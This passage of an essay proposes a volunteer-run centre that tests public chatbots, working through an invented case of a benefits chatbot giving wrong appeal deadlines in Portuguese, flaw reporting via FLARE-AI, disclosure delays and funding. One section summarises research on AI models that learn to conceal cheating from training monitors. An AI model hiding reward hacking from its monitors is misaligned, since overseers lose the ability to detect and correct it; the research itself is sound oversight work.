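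*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) shows how a language group might work. Five Indian civil society organisations suggested health topics and helped to shape the marking rules. Fifteen paid native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 270 questions in each language and marked the answers of three AI models. One sample question for the project was whether a person with low blood pressure could fast for the festival of Shivratri, which a test translated from English would probably not have included. Karya, the Indian data company that recruited the speakers, says the project, called Samiksha, has since collected more than 20,000 questions.

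Groups can also form around a profession. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes auditing tools that researchers designed with educators in Hawai‘i. Teachers or benefits advisers know what a wrong answer looks like and how it can harm the person who relies on it, which a general tester may not know.

Indymedia's consensus rule let one centre block another's plans, so a testing network should give nobody that power. A local group could publish under its own name whenever it liked. The network would add a finding to its verified list only after a second group had reproduced it. A third group that disagreed could attach its objection but not stop publication.

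### One complaint from start to finish

Suppose a city benefits office runs a chatbot on its website. A Portuguese-speaking woman asks how long she has to appeal against a refusal, and the chatbot answers 60 days. The law allows 30. She appeals on day 45 and is too late. (The case and all its numbers are invented.)

Before the centre publishes a user's report that a chatbot gave her the wrong appeal deadline, it needs the exact question and answer, the date, the web address and the official rule that the answer contradicts. The chatbot probably has no sharing link, so the centre would need a screen recording of the whole conversation. A volunteer removes her name and case details and asks her permission to publish. On the newswire, the centre states only that a user reported a wrong deadline, because nobody has yet checked whether the chatbot caused her to miss the appeal.

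Three other Portuguese speakers now ask the same question ten times each, on their own devices and in new sessions. Nine of the 30 answers say 60 days, which is enough to show that the fault is real. If all 30 answers had been right, the centre could have concluded only that the failure rate was probably below one in ten. In that case, it should label the report "not reproduced" and leave it up. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) warns that audits can miss harms that arise from how a person interacts with a personalised system, so a failed repetition does not disprove a complaint.

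To find out whether language is the cause, the group needs a controlled test. Native speakers write 240 questions about deadlines and eligibility, and a benefits adviser writes down the correct answers before testing begins. Testers ask each question once in Portuguese and once in English, in random order over the same few days. A translator translates the Portuguese answers into English and mixes them with the rest, so that the adviser marking them can't easily tell which ones were translated. A second Portuguese speaker checks the translations.

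| | English answer right | English answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Portuguese answer right | 168 | 12 |
| Portuguese answer wrong | 48 | 12 |

The chatbot was wrong on 60 questions in Portuguese (25 percent) and 24 in English (10 percent). To compare the languages, the group looks at the 60 questions it got wrong in only one of them, 48 in Portuguese and 12 in English. If language made no difference, there would be about 30 of each, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 300,000 tests. The group can say that the chatbot gives worse answers in Portuguese to questions like these. It doesn't know how many claimants received a wrong answer, because only the office and its supplier have the logs.

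The centre then writes to the benefits office, the company that supplied the chatbot and, if it can identify it, the developer of the underlying model. The letter includes the method, the results, half of the questions and a publication date. The centre also asks which model was running, when the fault began and how many people asked about appeals in Portuguese. It should keep proof of when it sent the letter. Meanwhile, it warns Portuguese speakers that the deadline is 30 days, because any delay in telling them could cause someone to miss the chance to appeal.

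Before publication, someone who did not run the test checks the figures against the saved answers. The article includes the dates, the marked answers to the 120 questions already sent to the company, and any reply from the company in full. The article says the chatbot "gave wrong answers to 25 percent of our Portuguese questions", a claim that is easier to defend than "misleads a quarter of Portuguese speakers".

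The centre keeps the other 120 questions, chosen at random, unpublished for a second round. Suppose the company announces a repair and the Portuguese error rate falls to 5 percent on the published questions but only to 23 percent on the unpublished ones. The company has then corrected particular answers without fixing the underlying fault. If the centre itself made a mistake, such as the adviser marking ten answers against an outdated rule, it should put a dated correction at the top of the article, recalculate the result, leave the old version readable and tell everyone who received the first letter.

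### FLARE-AI and the lessons of software security

Even finding the right person to notify can be hard. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. One of OpenAI's reporting forms has seven fields, while the one from MITRE, an American research organisation, has 53. Someone who finds the same flaw in several companies' models has to start again with each form.

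FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released on 1 July 2026 after consulting 49 experts, is a single form for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. The people who file reports wanted a short form, and the companies that receive them wanted detail. As a compromise, the form has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and users see only those relevant to their case. Two questions, whether harm has already occurred and whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, sort reports into four types. The benefits complaint would probably count as a real-world incident, because somebody missed an appeal. The user then chooses who should receive the report, and the system produces it in a format that other organisations' software can read.

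Much of this comes from software security, where people have spent three decades developing coordinated disclosure. When a flaw affects many companies' programs, a coordination centre contacts them all, and a public identifier called a CVE number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a similar centre for AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, FLARE-AI connects to an existing coordination centre, CERT, whose staff review reports and can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies.

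The comparison with software security holes is imperfect. A hole is usually either open or closed, but a chatbot often fails only some of the time, and an unannounced update can make the fault impossible to reproduce.

Using FLARE-AI would save a centre from writing some of its letters, but the centre would still have to do all of its own testing. FLARE-AI does not verify reports, store them centrally or format them for regulators. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes it as a demo that so far delivers reports to only a few organisations. The centre would still have to write separately to the benefits office, which bought its chatbot rather than building it.

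### When to publish

Shayne Longpre, who helped create FLARE-AI, complains in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* that people either email flaws privately to the developer, who never mentions them again, or broadcast them on social media. Neither approach ensures a repair. Publishing immediately warns users and prevents the company from burying the finding, but waiting gives the company a chance to correct a mistaken accusation and keeps a dangerous method away from criminals until there is a defence. Longpre and colleagues cite research on ordinary software that found disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' repairs.

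But a company's announcement of a repair shouldn't settle the matter. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, explains how a developer can believe it has cured a fault that continues out of sight. The developer uses a monitor, often another AI model, to catch a model cheating at its tasks, and penalises each case it catches during training. In Hochberg's mathematical model, training then favours concealed cheating over open cheating whenever

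detection rate for open cheating − detection rate for concealed cheating > cost of concealment

where the cost is a fraction of the reward for completing the task. If the monitor catches 90 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating, concealment wins unless it costs more than 0.6 of the reward. Alarms then fall, just as they would if the cheating had stopped. The penalty does restore honest work on tasks the model is confident it can solve, but on other tasks concealed cheating can persist if it pays better than honesty. A separate monitor that the developer never uses in training can help to tell a cure from concealment, provided it is better at catching concealed cheating.

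This result is mainly theoretical. Hochberg also reanalysed 266 real training runs and found that large gaps between passing the visible tests and passing all the tests were less common under heavier penalties, so the data do not show that penalties increased concealment.

Hochberg's model describes AI training, but companies probably face a similar incentive. If a supplier suffers only when outsiders catch a fault, it can protect itself by repairing the fault or by making it harder to catch, such as by correcting only its system's answers to the published questions or blocking testers' accounts. The 120 unpublished questions serve the same purpose as the separate monitor. Hochberg also finds that rewarding a model for honestly reporting that it can't do a task can displace concealed cheating, if the developer checks some of those reports. A centre could likewise give clear credit to companies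 that disclose a fault before anyone else finds it, and test some of their claims.

The right delay depends on who could use the information. These periods are suggestions:

| Finding | First step | Full publication |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong public information, such as an appeal deadline | Publish the correct information at once and notify the company | After 7 days, with or without a reply |
| Worse treatment of one group | Notify the company once a second group has reproduced it | After 14 days |
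| A working method of defeating safeguards | Notify the company and a coordination centre | A summary after 90 days, but the method only if it no longer works |
| Suspected sexual images of children | Stop testing and tell the authorities | Never publish the material |

### The AI Resist List

The AI Resist List, which went online in May 2026, shows how people in many countries can maintain a shared archive about AI. The journalist Karen Hao announced it with roughly 30 examples of people opposing the large AI companies, along with eight projects that offer alternatives (spitevillage, 2026, *Karen Hao's AI Resist List*). The researchers and journalists who built it worked across seven time zones. Two reporters with experience of migration, one from Syria and one based on the US-Mexico border, did the first mapping.

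The project's editors are much more selective than Indymedia's were. Molnar (2026), in *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, explains that the team contacted every initiative before publication and included none without its consent, except for one person it could not reach, whose case a lawsuit had documented. Ruth and Meyers (2026), who both worked on the project, call it a "curated journalistic resource" in *Tech Futures*, though they invite contributions. A testing centre should also ask people who report harm for consent, but it can't give companies the same veto.

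Unlike a test, the list documents people's responses to AI rather than the behaviour of an AI system. In one case, a Japanese union petitioned a Tokyo labour commission to make IBM disclose the data its AI used to help set wages, and won a settlement with terms in its favour. The entry is useful to other unions, but it cannot show whether the software treated anyone unfairly. However, the union sought information that no outside tester could have obtained by prompting the system.

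The list is presented as a sample meant to give people hope. That is a reasonable aim for a campaign archive, but a testing centre also has to keep its dull results, including complaints it could not reproduce and tests that a product passed. Otherwise nobody could tell how often its suspicions are right.

### Objections to a volunteer-run centre

Critics will suspect activists of finding what they set out to find, and they have some evidence. In a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026), 16 queer people in four groups looked for harms in four types of AI system. All four groups traced harms to how developers had defined the problem and collected data. The organisers admit that the shared worksheets may have steered the groups towards similar answers, and they had no other audit for comparison. A centre can reduce this bias by fixing its marking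 rules in advance and asking a group with no stake in the result to repeat the test. Hiring experts would not remove the problem. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026) notes that expert auditors use their own discretion when a standard is ambiguous and may have commercial reasons not to challenge the status quo.

A false accusation could ruin a small supplier before it is corrected. Reproducing results and giving the company advance notice will catch many errors, but testers and the company may still disagree about what counts as a failure. Longpre and colleagues describe an event at the hacker conference DEF CON where participants had to support their reports with statistics and an independent panel handled disputes. A centre could set up a similar panel, with neither side choosing its members alone.

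Some findings are more likely to help criminals than others. A list of wrong appeal deadlines is of little use to them, but a collection of unrepaired security flaws would be an obvious target for theft. A centre without professional security should pass on its reports of such flaws and keep no copies.

Testing can also harm volunteers. One group in the workshop warned that workers who label hateful content for moderation systems can develop anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress from repeated exposure. Pranav and colleagues add that queer workers may find abuse aimed at people like themselves especially hard to bear. Volunteers who check whether a chatbot produces hate speech would see much the same material, so they need short shifts, the right to refuse a task and someone to talk to. People who report harm also need protection. A benefits claimant may fear reprisals from the benefits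 office, which is a good reason to publish the test without her case.

A centre that waits for complaints will mostly hear about well-known chatbots. *AI workshop for civil society* (Desyana, 2025) reports that participants at a 2025 workshop in Bali for activists, journalists and lawyers from Indonesia and Malaysia found it hard even to identify where banks and public services were using AI. Trade groups can help because a benefits adviser who sees the same odd mistake in ten clients' letters may suspect software that no single client would notice.

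Funding is the hardest objection to answer. Microsoft's research arm in India helped to design Samiksha, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on FLARE-AI. Neither fact shows that a company distorted the work, but a counter-auditor would lose credibility if it accepted similar help from a company it tests. Relying on volunteers instead would exclude people who can't afford to work unpaid, and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful AI, argues that outsiders who look for algorithmic harms need fair pay.

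Individual tests can be cheap. Samiksha paid 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each marked answer. At those rates, writing the 240 Portuguese questions and marking all 480 answers would cost 12,000 rupees, or roughly $140, though wages in most rich countries would make the work several times more expensive. Rent, legal advice and staff to handle complaints would cost far more. Small donations might pay for the tests, but a permanent centre would need a steadier source of money, such as the rental income that keeps the Urbana media centre open. The testing centre should publish the name of every large donor and refuse money from any company whose products it might test.
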